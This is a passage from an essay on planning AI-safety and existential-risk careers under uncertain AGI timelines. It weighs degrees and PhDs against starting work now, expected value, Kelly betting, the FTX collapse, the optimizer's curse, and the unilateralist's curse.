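With a single deadline at the end of 2033, the two choices tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the usual effect equal seven years of ordinary work. But the author argues that the person should plan around when people will make important decisions about AI, adjusted for how much one person can influence them, rather than around the arrival of AGI. Those decisions will come both before and after AGI arrives. The author takes the first column below from a conversation with Greenblatt, and the second from answers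 to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The degree is slightly better by the first column alone. Up to 2036, a person without it can work on 60% of the decisions, while a person with it can work on 45% at 1.4 times the effect, equivalent to 63%. After adjusting for leverage, the degree is much worse, at 61 points against 87, because the student is in class during the two years the author considers most important.

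The result depends heavily on the leverage of 3, which the author says may be totally wrong. The degree is the worse choice at any leverage above 1.2. At a leverage of 3, the degree would have to double the person's yearly effect to break even. The calculation also assumes that a beginner is fully effective from the first day. If the beginner were only half as effective during 2027 and 2028, starting work would still be better by a small margin, but below 40% effectiveness the degree would be better.

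This result differs from the student's example, where investing wins easily, mainly because the two people expect different gains from preparation. The student expects to become about ten times as effective, and the policy graduate expects to become 1.4 times as effective. A tenfold gain is worth waiting for under almost any reasonable timeline, but a 40% gain is worth a two-year wait only if those two years aren't unusually important. The post's author, who had taken four years' leave from a master's course, did not expect to go back.

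### Whether to do a PhD

A PhD takes longer than a master's and can change a researcher's ability more, so it is a better test of the argument. Lawsen (2023) drew on experience as an adviser at 80,000 Hours in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*. At the time, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was July 2027, by a fairly modest definition. Many readers took this to mean that a six-year PhD would end too late.

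Lawsen showed that the conclusion did not follow even if those forecasts were right and work after AGI were worthless. The site gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then six years away, and a 9% chance that it already existed by the question's definition. A career that began six years late would therefore keep 41/91, or about 45%, of its value. The PhD would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective.

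Lawsen thought personal fit could easily make a bigger difference than that. Supervision ranges from close support to almost none, only some projects are relevant to alignment, and some students find the years miserable. Students also do research during a PhD, so it isn't simply a delay. Collin Burns, for example, published a notable paper in the second year of his. But Lawsen thought very short timelines made a PhD less attractive, partly because academics have less access to the most advanced models. He also considered it a mistake to start one without first checking whether a job was available.

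One commenter replied that this understated the urgency because it treated a year of work as equally valuable no matter when it was done. The safety field was growing by perhaps 40% a year, and the commenter expected it to grow by 10% to 20% a year even at the time of greatest danger. A year spent building the field is therefore worth 10% to 20% more if done a year sooner, since the people it brings in can recruit others. The commenter estimated that a year of this work now might be worth three to ten years of it a decade later. Some research steps must also be done in order, so 100 people working for one year will achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

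Adding this to Lawsen's calculation raises the standard a PhD has to meet. If work is worth 10% to 20% more for each year sooner it happens, a six-year wait requires a roughly fourfold to sevenfold gain, rather than a little over twofold. A PhD that tripled the quality of someone's research would justify the wait under Lawsen's calculation, but not after the commenter's adjustment.

Lawsen accepted that early work can be worth more but listed several considerations that favor doing a PhD first. A PhD replaces a person's most junior years of work, which are usually the least productive. Researchers working shortly before AGI will have a better idea of what it will look like. If a field grows mainly by adding beginners, people able to lead research become more valuable over time. Leaving a PhD is also easier than starting one later, although this doesn't help someone who changes their mind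 because AGI has arrived.

His point about leaders has held up well, since by 2026 the safety field had plenty of beginners and too few experienced people to supervise them. But that shortage does not show that a PhD is the only way to train supervisors. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at training research leads, but that most jobs in the field call for different preparation. He says a strong engineer who wants to run experiments, for instance, should join a great team. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues against the degree because it takes three to seven years depending on the country, employers in machine learning and AI safety care more about good work than degrees, and a company or nonprofit often gives more regular supervision.

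Both sides could accept another commenter's suggestion to Lawsen that the shorter the timelines, the better a PhD should suit someone before they choose it. Someone who begins a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. Greenblatt's forecast implies that AI will more likely than not have automated AI research by then, while Ord's implies that there will probably still be years of work left. There is a good case for a PhD under either forecast if the student has an excellent supervisor, a project that matters during the PhD and an ambition to lead research. The case is weaker for a student who mainly wants a credential. It is doubtful under Ord's forecast and poor under Greenblatt's.

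### Different bets at different ages

In 2026 Todd gave advice to 80,000 Hours that depends on a person's career stage. He planned around three scenarios. In the first, AI automates AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods reach their limits and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

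He said younger people should generally focus on the second scenario. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, but someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Established people have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the first scenario.

Todd described the best year to aim for as the point where two curves cross: a person's rising ability and the falling leverage of work on AI. More exactly, another year of preparation is worthwhile if the gain in ability outweighs the value lost to delay. Suppose each year's delay cuts the value of a person's work by 20%, through lower leverage and the chance of being too late. A graduate whose ability grows by 50% a year gains by waiting, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A senior official whose ability grows by 5% loses,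 because 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84. The graduate's growth will eventually slow, and waiting stops being worthwhile once it falls below 25% a year.

In *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Todd added that a person's horizon should extend to their most useful years, which may include several after AGI. He suggested that everyone plan for at least five or ten years. He also said that a year of training that made someone 20% more productive would make up for the lost time in four or five years, so it would be worthwhile even on a five-year horizon. But if the training takes up the first of those five years, the other four at 1.2 times the output produce only 4.8 years' worth of work, so the training would need to add 25% to break even. Retraining in machine learning or moving into policy can add far more than that.

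Employers settle many of these questions in practice. Todd's suggested route into AI safety takes a few months: a crash course, conversations with people in the field, a small project to show employers, and applications to jobs and fellowships. People who get a good offer can start at once, but many don't, and Todd advised them to spend a year or two learning a useful skill wherever they can, in a startup, in government or on a different problem. Someone who planned to start work on AI safety right away can therefore end up building skills elsewhere first, even if their views about AGI haven't changed.

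### Urgent work and risky work

None of Todd's steps for someone in a hurry involves a long shot. How soon a project produces results is separate from how much those results could vary, and there are examples of both fast and slow projects with high and low variance.

| | Results within a year or two | Results after five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly predictable | A job with an established safety team, or running its operations | A master's degree followed by policy work |
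| Likely to fail, with a small chance of very large success | A campaign for an immediate halt to AI development | Founding a research field, or reprogenetics |

A short deadline often favours the conventional choice. For example, a job might do one unit of good a year, starting now, while a speculative project has a 5% chance of doing 600 units after ten years, which is 30 on average. If AGI arrives in three years, the job achieves 3 units and the project achieves nothing. If it arrives in twenty, the job achieves 20 and the project averages 30. The job is the better choice only for someone more than about 77% sure of the early date.

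The student's example has the same feature. Staying at university has the more variable effect on the world, even though leaving to sprint looks more daring. Depending on the date of the deadline, sprinting achieves either 5 units or 2, while staying achieves either 50 or none. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the variance is about 2 for sprinting and 625 for staying.

Everyone who makes that gamble wins or loses together. If 100 students like this one all stay at university, they achieve 5,000 units if AGI takes longer and nothing if it comes soon. If ten of them sprint, the group gives up 480 units in the first case and has 50 in the second. On average, the group still achieves more if all 100 stay, but this assumes that the tenth sprinter adds as much as the first. The first few people ready for an early crisis may matter much more than the next few, in which case some of the students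 should sprint. Ord recommends that the whole AI safety field divide its efforts in this way. Somebody should prepare for each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them, and people can choose the date that suits their position.

A deadline has the opposite effect in the mathematics of gambling when behind, since a gambler with few rounds left may have to bet boldly. But the gambler's large bets pay out at once, while many of the boldest projects on existential risk take ten years or more. A short deadline can therefore strengthen the case for boldness while ruling out most bold projects. Someone who wants to take a long shot because time is short needs one that could succeed in the time left. Developing a new theory of alignment or training a new generation of researchers usually takes too long.

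## How far can expected value settle the choice?

The rule for planning around an uncertain date ranks careers by expected value, as do most people in this debate. A risk-neutral person would follow the ranking and leave a job certain to do 20 units of good for a project with a 5% chance of doing 600, since the project's expected value is 30 units. Critics doubt that people should care so little about the likelihood of failure. They also doubt that anyone can estimate the 5% and the 600 well enough for their product to mean much.

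### One career among thousands

The people a project might save don't care who saves them, so one failed career matters little to the world if somebody else's succeeds. 80,000 Hours points out that if thousands of its readers each tried something with a 10% chance of working, hundreds would succeed. Suppose 1,000 people each face the choice in its earlier example, between a 90% chance of saving ten lives and a 10% chance of saving 200. If they all choose the safer option, they save about 9,000 people. If they all choose the riskier one, about 900 of them achieve nothing, but together they save about 20,000 people. The chance that they save fewer people than the cautious group is far below one in a million.

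As with the ten research teams in the earlier example, the projects have to fail for different reasons. If all 1,000 people rely on one untested idea with a 10% chance of being right, they will probably save nobody. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to be close to risk-neutral about resources only if each person is a small part of the total effort and their results aren't correlated with everyone else's.

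80,000 Hours argues that long shots are neglected because incentives make people cautious. An official who funds five promising projects in a row that fail will probably lose their job, while one who funds a great success might get a modest raise. 80,000 Hours also cites a study suggesting that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute got better results from medical research than the US National Institutes of Health, which tolerated less risk. The institute also picks scientists with outstanding records, so its attitude to risk may explain only part of the difference.

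### Funders that expect to fail

Open Philanthropy adopted a similar policy in 2016 under the name "hits-based giving". Karnofsky wrote that it would fund work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy resembles venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for everything else. If 99 of a hundred $1 million grants achieved nothing and one prevented 100,000 deaths, together they would do twice as much good as a hundred grants that each prevented 500.

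Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for crop research, which led to the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved over a billion people from starvation. Another is Katharine McCormick's funding of the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill, which governments and other funders would not support. He concluded that a funder looking for such hits cannot insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a case that is easy to explain in writing, because ideas with those advantages usually have funding already.

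People remember hits better than failures, as Karnofsky acknowledged. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study of whether the successes make up for the failures. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* lists some of the foundation's later successes, including early support for David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI, which helped him win a Nobel Prize in 2024, and campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. It also lists disappointments, such as research on genetically altering mosquitoes, which has not yet saved anyone from malaria. These examples show that hits happen, but not how many failures there are for each hit.

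A foundation can learn from its failures much faster than a person can. Coefficient Giving's staff forecast the success of their grants and check the results, so after a few hundred grants they can tell whether projects they gave a 10% chance succeed about 10% of the time. Someone who tries four such projects in a career has a 66% chance of failing at all of them if each has a 10% chance of success, and a 96% chance if each has a 1% chance. Four failures would be only weak evidence of which figure was right, so an individual who copies a foundation's tolerance of failure will find it much harder to copy its means of correcting bad estimates.

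### Kelly betting and the long run

People who can bet many times have a further reason for caution. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their wealth gamblers should stake on each bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose a winning bet pays the amount staked. Let p be the chance of winning and f the share staked. The average growth rate per bet is

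g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% each time, and one with a 51% chance should stake only 2%. The table shows what happens to a gambler who makes 100 bets with a 60% chance of winning each.

| Share staked on each bet | Average final wealth, as a multiple of the start | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
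| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 50 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 14,000 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The average keeps rising with the stake, so a risk-neutral gambler would stake everything. But that 83 million average comes entirely from the chance of winning all 100 bets in a row, which is less than one in a billion trillion. A gambler who stakes half each time also has a good average, but typically loses 97% of the money.

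Kelly's rule is central to Garrabrant's defence of cautious betting. He describes two arguments that made the rule seem irrelevant to his community, one of which is that the world may end soon. The rule's advantage emerges over many rounds of betting, so it doesn't apply to people who expect only a few more.

The other argument is that each person controls only a small share of the total. Suppose a movement has 1,000 units of money, the value of that money to the world rises with the logarithm of the total, and one member has a single unit. Doubling that unit raises the logarithm by 0.0009995, and losing it lowers the logarithm by 0.0010005. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the member can be nearly risk-neutral even though the movement as a whole should be cautious.

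Garrabrant replies that the members are not making separate decisions, because effective altruists reason alike. A person who decides to gamble is therefore partly deciding for many others. For example, 100 people might each hold 1% of a movement's money and stake it all on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling it. If they bet on independent events, the total rises by 20% on average, and the chance that it falls is under 2%. If they all bet on the same event, the movement has a 40% chance of losing everything.

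Garrabrant accepts that similar reasoning is harmless if the results are independent, so his reply applies most strongly to people who share a risk as well as an argument. If many AI safety researchers leave their jobs for projects that all require AGI to be at least ten years away, they will succeed or fail together, like the students who all stayed at university.

His answer to the argument based on a near end is weaker. He thinks Kelly's rule is good even for a single bet because it gives fair weight to each view a person finds plausible, and he warns against abandoning a lifelong habit of caution in the last round. But he admits that he has no complete mathematical theory to replace expected value, and the earlier results on gambling against a deadline show that a person with few bets left can have good reason to stake more than the Kelly amount.

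### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried took risk neutrality further than almost anyone. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and said he would give his fortune away. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would play, provided the two Earths could not affect each other. When Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

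Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. Ten rounds raise it by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. If anything is left, there are 1,024 Earths. After 35 rounds, the expected number has doubled, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 17 billion.

Under Kelly's rule, a gambler with these odds would stake 2% of their wealth at a time. Ten such bets raise expected wealth by only 0.4%, but the gambler can't go broke. Nobody can stake 2% of the Earth's existence, and diminishing returns don't apply if a second Earth is as valuable as the first. Someone who refuses the game therefore needs another reason, such as that new people don't make up for the deaths of existing ones, or that no one may take such a risk on everyone else's behalf. 80,000 Hours would refuse even if it knew the probabilities were right. It accepts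 that this departs from expected value and that the known alternatives also have paradoxes.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the staff of its charitable Future Fund resigned, as 80,000 Hours (2022) recorded in a note to its interview with Sam Bankman-Fried. A jury later convicted him of fraud. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and called him a man "willing to flip a coin" on whether life on Earth continues. The judge also said Bankman-Fried knew that Alameda was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas, according to a court report that Cowen (2024) reproduced in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

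FTX's collapse alone cannot refute risk neutrality, because anyone who repeatedly stakes everything should expect to lose it eventually. Bankman-Fried had told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful people, and perhaps also among the least successful. But even a strictly risk-neutral calculation has to count the customers' losses and the damage to the causes he supported, and leaving these out made the gamble look much better than it was. Most moral views, including that of 80,000 Hours, would also forbid taking the customers' money regardless of the expected value.

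The collapse is therefore better evidence about how people use expected value than about whether the principle is true. Someone who accepts failure as normal, expects to do enormous good and answers to nobody has little to stop them from ignoring the harm to others. The collapse does not show that his philosophy caused the fraud, since plenty of people with no interest in philosophy have misused their customers' money.

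80,000 Hours had encouraged the same attitude. Before FTX collapsed, its article on ambition praised Bankman-Fried for taking seriously the idea of becoming a billionaire. In April 2022 the description of its podcast interview with him called it "totally rational" to choose a 10% chance of donating $15 billion over a guaranteed $1 billion. After the collapse, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, withdrew this claim in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*. He called it something between an oversimplification and an error, and wrote that FTX was not just a gamble that happened to fail.

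On Wiblin's corrected view, the better choice depends on how much money a field already has. If the value of money rises with its logarithm, as 80,000 Hours guesses for a whole cause, a certain $1 billion is better than a 10% chance of $15 billion for a field that would otherwise have less than about $11.5 billion, and the gamble is better for a richer field. Wiblin would take the certain billion, because $15 billion would multiply by two to five the funding of the neglected causes that Bankman-Fried favoured. One reader disagreed, thinking the field could still spend that much well. But Wiblin would take a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, since either sum is tiny compared with what others give.

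Few people choosing a career have to choose between sums in the billions, but Wiblin's other warnings apply to them more directly. Donors tend to lose money at the same time, for example in a recession, so even a small donor should not assume that others will make up for a failed gamble. Once a project has employees and grantees who depend on it, a founder who stakes everything may also leave them with half-finished work.

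### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Someone comfortable with risk still has to estimate each project's expected value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a person who chooses the project with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. This happens because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high.

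Suppose several projects are all worth the same, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of a hundred by 2.51. A person who searches longer for a brilliant idea will therefore tend to find one that looks better, even if all the ideas are equally good.

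*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate may still be making the best choice and only be too optimistic about it. That is true if all the estimates are equally reliable, but when some are much rougher, the choice itself can be wrong. For example, a person might be choosing among ten ordinary projects, each worth 5 units of good and estimated with an error of 1, and ten speculative ones, each worth 4 and estimated with an error of 2. The highest ordinary estimate averages about 6.5 and the highest speculative one about 7.1. More often than not, a person who trusts these estimates will choose a speculative project and do one unit less good as a result.

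One reader of Gelman's blog recognised the same pattern in contracts. The builder who bids lowest has often underestimated the cost, and loses money on the job. A builder who knows this can add a margin to every bid. Someone choosing a career similarly needs to discount their estimate of each project's value, and to discount it more for the projects they know least about.

### How large the discount should be

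In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), the charity evaluator's cofounder Karnofsky proposed a way to discount estimates that rest on little evidence. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate addressed this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each set at the site's average of 3.66. With the same ten reviews added, the restaurants would score 3.97 and 4.70.

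For projects, the imaginary reviews become a prior, meaning what a person would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. Let the prior have a mean of a and a standard deviation of b, and let the estimate be x with an error of e. If both follow bell curves,

corrected value = (a/b² + x/e²) ÷ (1/b² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. The table applies it to a speculative project with an estimate of 10 and a well-studied one with an estimate of 3, using a prior mean of 1 for both.

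| Situation | Speculative project (estimate 10) | Well-studied project (estimate 3, error 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation 1, speculative error 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Projects vary more (prior standard deviation 3), speculative error 3 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Prior standard deviation 1, further study cuts the speculative error to 1 | 5.5 | 2.6 |

In the first row, the project that looked more than three times as good is the worse choice. The order changes if the prior standard deviation is above 1.5, because people who believe projects differ enormously in value discount a high estimate much less. That belief is also part of 80,000 Hours' case for long shots. Karnofsky admitted he could not formally justify any particular prior. Someone starting an unusual alignment project could compare it with the average AI safety project, the average research project or the average new organisation,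 and these comparisons might give very different answers.

The last row suggests trying to reduce the error in the estimate. If the error falls to about 2.1 or less and the estimate stays at 10, the speculative project is better even with the narrow prior. The estimate will usually fall as the person learns more, but then they have avoided a mistake. A few months spent testing an idea, or asking experts to find its faults, can be more useful than another optimistic calculation. This also helps reconcile Karnofsky's scepticism in 2011 with his enthusiasm for long shots in 2016, since he expected Open Philanthropy's staff to study each field deeply before betting on an unpopular idea.

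Karnofsky thinks most people discount expected value estimates far too little. In 2010 Will Crouch (now Will MacAskill) argued that a charity that treats children for parasitic worms was excellent even if it wasted every dollar outside its main programmes. That much waste would raise the cost of a year of healthy life only from $3.40 to $4.60. The evaluator's staff later found five errors in the spreadsheet behind the $3.40, and the corrected figure was about $326. Crouch had allowed for a quarter of the money being wasted, but the estimate was wrong by a factor of nearly a hundred. This error occurred in public health, where researchers run trials and count patients. A guess about how much a new theory of alignment would reduce the risk of extinction could easily be further off.

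Because it assumes a bell curve, the formula heavily discounts extravagant claims. Karnofsky considered an action with an estimated value of X and an error just as large, when the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. He used this to answer "Pascal's Mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused.

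But a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes a value of 1,000 practically impossible from the start, and the Green Revolution was thousands of times as valuable as a typical grant. Karnofsky allowed for applying the formula to the logarithm of a project's value instead. Suppose a typical project is worth 1 unit, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten for both the prior and the estimate's error. An estimate of 1,000 then shrinks to a median of about 32, which is a severe discount but still far better than a typical project. People who use Karnofsky's argument against long shots therefore need to say how unequal they think projects are.

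### Following tiny chances

Even a severe discount may not matter if the stakes are large enough. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad examines a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. That makes more than 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. On these figures, almost any chance of preventing extinction seems to outweigh everything else a person could do.

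Philosophers use the name "fanaticism" for the principle behind this, which holds that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a given certain benefit if the prize is large enough. In "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), Hayden Wilkinson argues that people who reject the principle must accept something stranger. Suppose someone starts with a certain benefit and makes a series of trades, each of which multiplies the size of the prize by 10 and its probability by 0.99. Each trade seems an improvement, but after about 1,375 of them the person has swapped the certain benefit for a one in a million chance of a gigantic prize. Anyone who thinks this is a mistake must say which trade was bad, and why a prize ten times as large could not make up for such a slight drop in probability.

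Bradley Monton takes the opposite side in "How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility" (2019). He thinks people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however large the prize, because otherwise they may give up everything they have for bets they will almost certainly lose. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any chance below one in 10,000. A driver who applied this rule to each trip would never wear a seat belt. Monton would ignore only far smaller chances and leaves the threshold to each person's judgement, but under any exact threshold, a trivial difference in probability can determine whether a chance counts at all.

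A threshold also leads to bad decisions when people work together. One person's work on reprogenetics, in the earlier example, reduced the risk of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, or three chances in 100,000. Buffon would ignore that. But if 1,000 people each contributed as much, they would reduce the risk by about three percentage points, which nobody should ignore. Most careers in existential risk are small contributions to an effort that could have a large total effect, and a person can defend them without accepting fanaticism.

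The main difficulty with tiny chances is often measuring them. Records of past applicants or new companies can help someone tell a one in ten chance from one in a hundred, but no record can help them tell one in ten million from one in ten billion, even though the expected values differ a thousandfold. 80,000 Hours does not recommend acting on such chances alone, and it consults several moral views before accepting a surprising conclusion, particularly one that would justify harming people.

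### Wanting to have made a difference

Many people want to be confident that they personally did some good, so they would take the steady job even if the long shot had a higher expected value. They are cautious about their own contribution, whereas a Kelly bettor is cautious about the total. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill argue in "On the desire to make a difference" (2024) that caution about one's own contribution can conflict with wanting the world to be better.

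Suppose a coin toss will decide whether other rescuers save 100 people or nobody. One volunteer can add ten rescues for certain, making the total 110 or 10. Another plan would interfere with the other rescuers if they were going to succeed and help greatly if they were going to fail, making the total 11 or 111. An even chance of 111 or 11 is clearly better than an even chance of 110 or 10. But under the second plan, the volunteer's own effect would be either 89 fewer lives saved or 111 more. A volunteer who is cautious about their own effect may therefore choose the certain ten, leaving the world with worse prospects.

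Such caution does more damage when many people share it. If 1,000 people each save one life for certain rather than take a 1% chance of saving 200, because the gamble has a 99% chance of achieving nothing, together they save 1,000 people. If they had all taken independent gambles, they would have saved 2,000 on average, with about a 3% chance of saving fewer than 1,000.

The desire to make a difference can also push people the other way, toward long shots. A person who dreams of saving the world may prefer a 1% chance of saving it themselves to a job that adds more to other people's chances of saving it. People can check for both mistakes by asking which choice they would want a stranger in their position to make.

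### If the danger lasts

Thorstad's objection concerns the value of success. In "Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils", he argues that a high risk of extinction can make reducing that risk less important, rather than more important as people usually think, because humanity may survive this century's danger only to die out in the next.

Suppose the risk is r in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then

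v × (1 − r)/r

and lowering this century's risk alone by an amount d adds d × v/r. If the risk is 2% a century, removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth half a century of human life. If it is 20%, the same reduction is worth only a twentieth of a century. Removing this century's risk completely is worth exactly one century in both cases.

Bostrom's calculation assumes a much longer future. Thorstad points out that humanity has a one in 100 million chance of surviving ten million centuries only if the risk in each century is below about two in a million. Many effective altruists think the present risk is above 10% a century, so what Bostrom calls a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would require cutting the risk per century more than 50,000-fold and keeping it that low.

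The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. One commenter modeled ten centuries at 10% risk, followed by a risk of one in a million. In this model, removing one percentage point of this century's risk is worth about 3,900 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 10% forever. The commenter put the probability of such a safe period at at least 5%, which still leaves an expected gain of about 190 centuries. Thorstad's argument therefore matters most to people who are almost certain that the danger will never fall. He doubts there is good enough reason to expect such a dramatic fall, but to defeat the reply he would have to show that it is extremely unlikely.

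It also matters less to people who are concerned with those alive today. Over eight billion people would die if humanity went extinct in the next ten years, so lowering the chance of that by one percentage point would save more than 80 million of them on average, whatever happens in later centuries.

Facing several dangers at once has a similar effect. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* assumes that humanity survives only if it escapes all of them. If AI has a 90% chance of ending the world and engineered diseases have a 10% chance, removing a percentage point of risk from disease is worth only a ninth as much as removing a point from AI, because AI would probably kill the people saved from disease. Someone with these estimates would have to be more than nine times as good at reducing the risk from disease as the risk from AI to choose to work on disease.

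None of this helps much in choosing between a steady job and a long shot that would both reduce the same danger for the same length of time, since a shorter future lowers the value of both equally. It does help if the effect of one would last longer. With a constant risk of 10% a century, halving this century's risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future, while halving the risk permanently adds ten centuries, or 20 times as much. A project with a 10% chance of halving the risk permanently would then have twice the expected value of one certain to halve it for a single century.

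## What if a bold project makes things worse?

Calculations in favour of long shots usually count failure as zero. That works for startup investors, who can't lose more than they put in and are looking for a "unicorn", a company worth over a billion dollars. In *How x-risk projects are different from startups* (2019), Jan Kulveit argued that this model doesn't fit projects meant to shape the long-term future. Their funders also have to worry about "anti-unicorns", because a small team can do harm many orders of magnitude larger than the project itself.

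A single very harmful project can cancel out the gains from hits-based giving. If one grant in a hundred does enormous good, another does equally enormous harm, and the rest achieve nothing, the hundred grants together have no net benefit.

Kulveit suspected that the most harmful projects might be ones that achieve their goals, because a competent team can change the world in a way that isn't obviously wrong. His hypothetical example was persuading an international regulator to certify AI systems as safe before anyone has done the basic research. The certificates could work as designed and still give governments a false sense of security. A funder who checks only whether a team is capable won't catch this problem, since a more capable team would spread the certificates further.

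Kulveit did not want readers to conclude that they should stop starting or funding projects. In the comments, he said that an oversimplified version of this belief had already led the community to lose some good work. He said opinion had swung from starting everything to starting very little, and was now swinging back. One reader thought people gave the risk too much weight and asked for real cases. Kulveit replied that he could probably list ten risky projects or actions, but expected naming them to mostly cause controversy. His reluctance is understandable, but without examples outsiders can't judge how common anti-unicorns are.

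### How well-meant projects do harm

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes several routes to accidental harm and says the danger is greatest in "fragile fields". These are new fields with no settled reputation or expert consensus, where people can't easily tell whether they are succeeding. The article rates global health as fairly safe and AI policy as perhaps the riskiest area 80,000 Hours recommends.

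A failed project can damage the reputation of everyone else in its field, as FTX's collapse did for the causes its founder supported. Similarly, in climate research, some companies hoped to make money by adding iron to the sea, which feeds plankton that absorb carbon. According to MIT Technology Review's *The flawed logic of rushing out extreme climate interventions*, these early commercial efforts led international bodies to propose restrictions.

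A project can also crowd out better attempts, because people avoid a task somebody else has announced. 80,000 Hours gives itself as an example. After it said it would research how to do good with a career, no other effective altruists started a similar project for some time. It has also heard from people who decided not to start a local group because one already existed, and the existing group then became inactive.

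Weak projects also take up experienced people's time. One commenter on Kulveit's post cited Intentional Insights, an organisation that other effective altruists investigated at length, and guessed that the investigation took several weeks of senior staff time. Another commenter thought the affair had done almost no damage.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example of the spread of dangerous information. In the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept the secret. The staff of the Progressive, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that ending that secrecy was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb.

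A bold project can also speed up the hazard itself, a risk that 80,000 Hours' list omits but that may worry AI safety researchers most. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. Other physicists in Britain had the same idea within months, so staying silent might only have delayed the project.

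Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call either the Progressive's decision or Rotblat's a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made one when he released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues show that when any member of a group can act alone, harmful actions happen too often even if everybody means well. Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, so the most optimistic country determines the outcome.

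Suppose that an action is in fact harmful. Each person estimates its value with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Let p be the chance that a person's error is large enough to make the action look good. That person holds back with probability 1 − p. If N people make independent errors, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

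P(somebody acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If twenty people each have a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful action as worth taking, the chance that all twenty get it right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Someone therefore takes the harmful action 64% of the time.

| People able to act | Each has a 1% chance of misjudging | 5% chance | 16% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |
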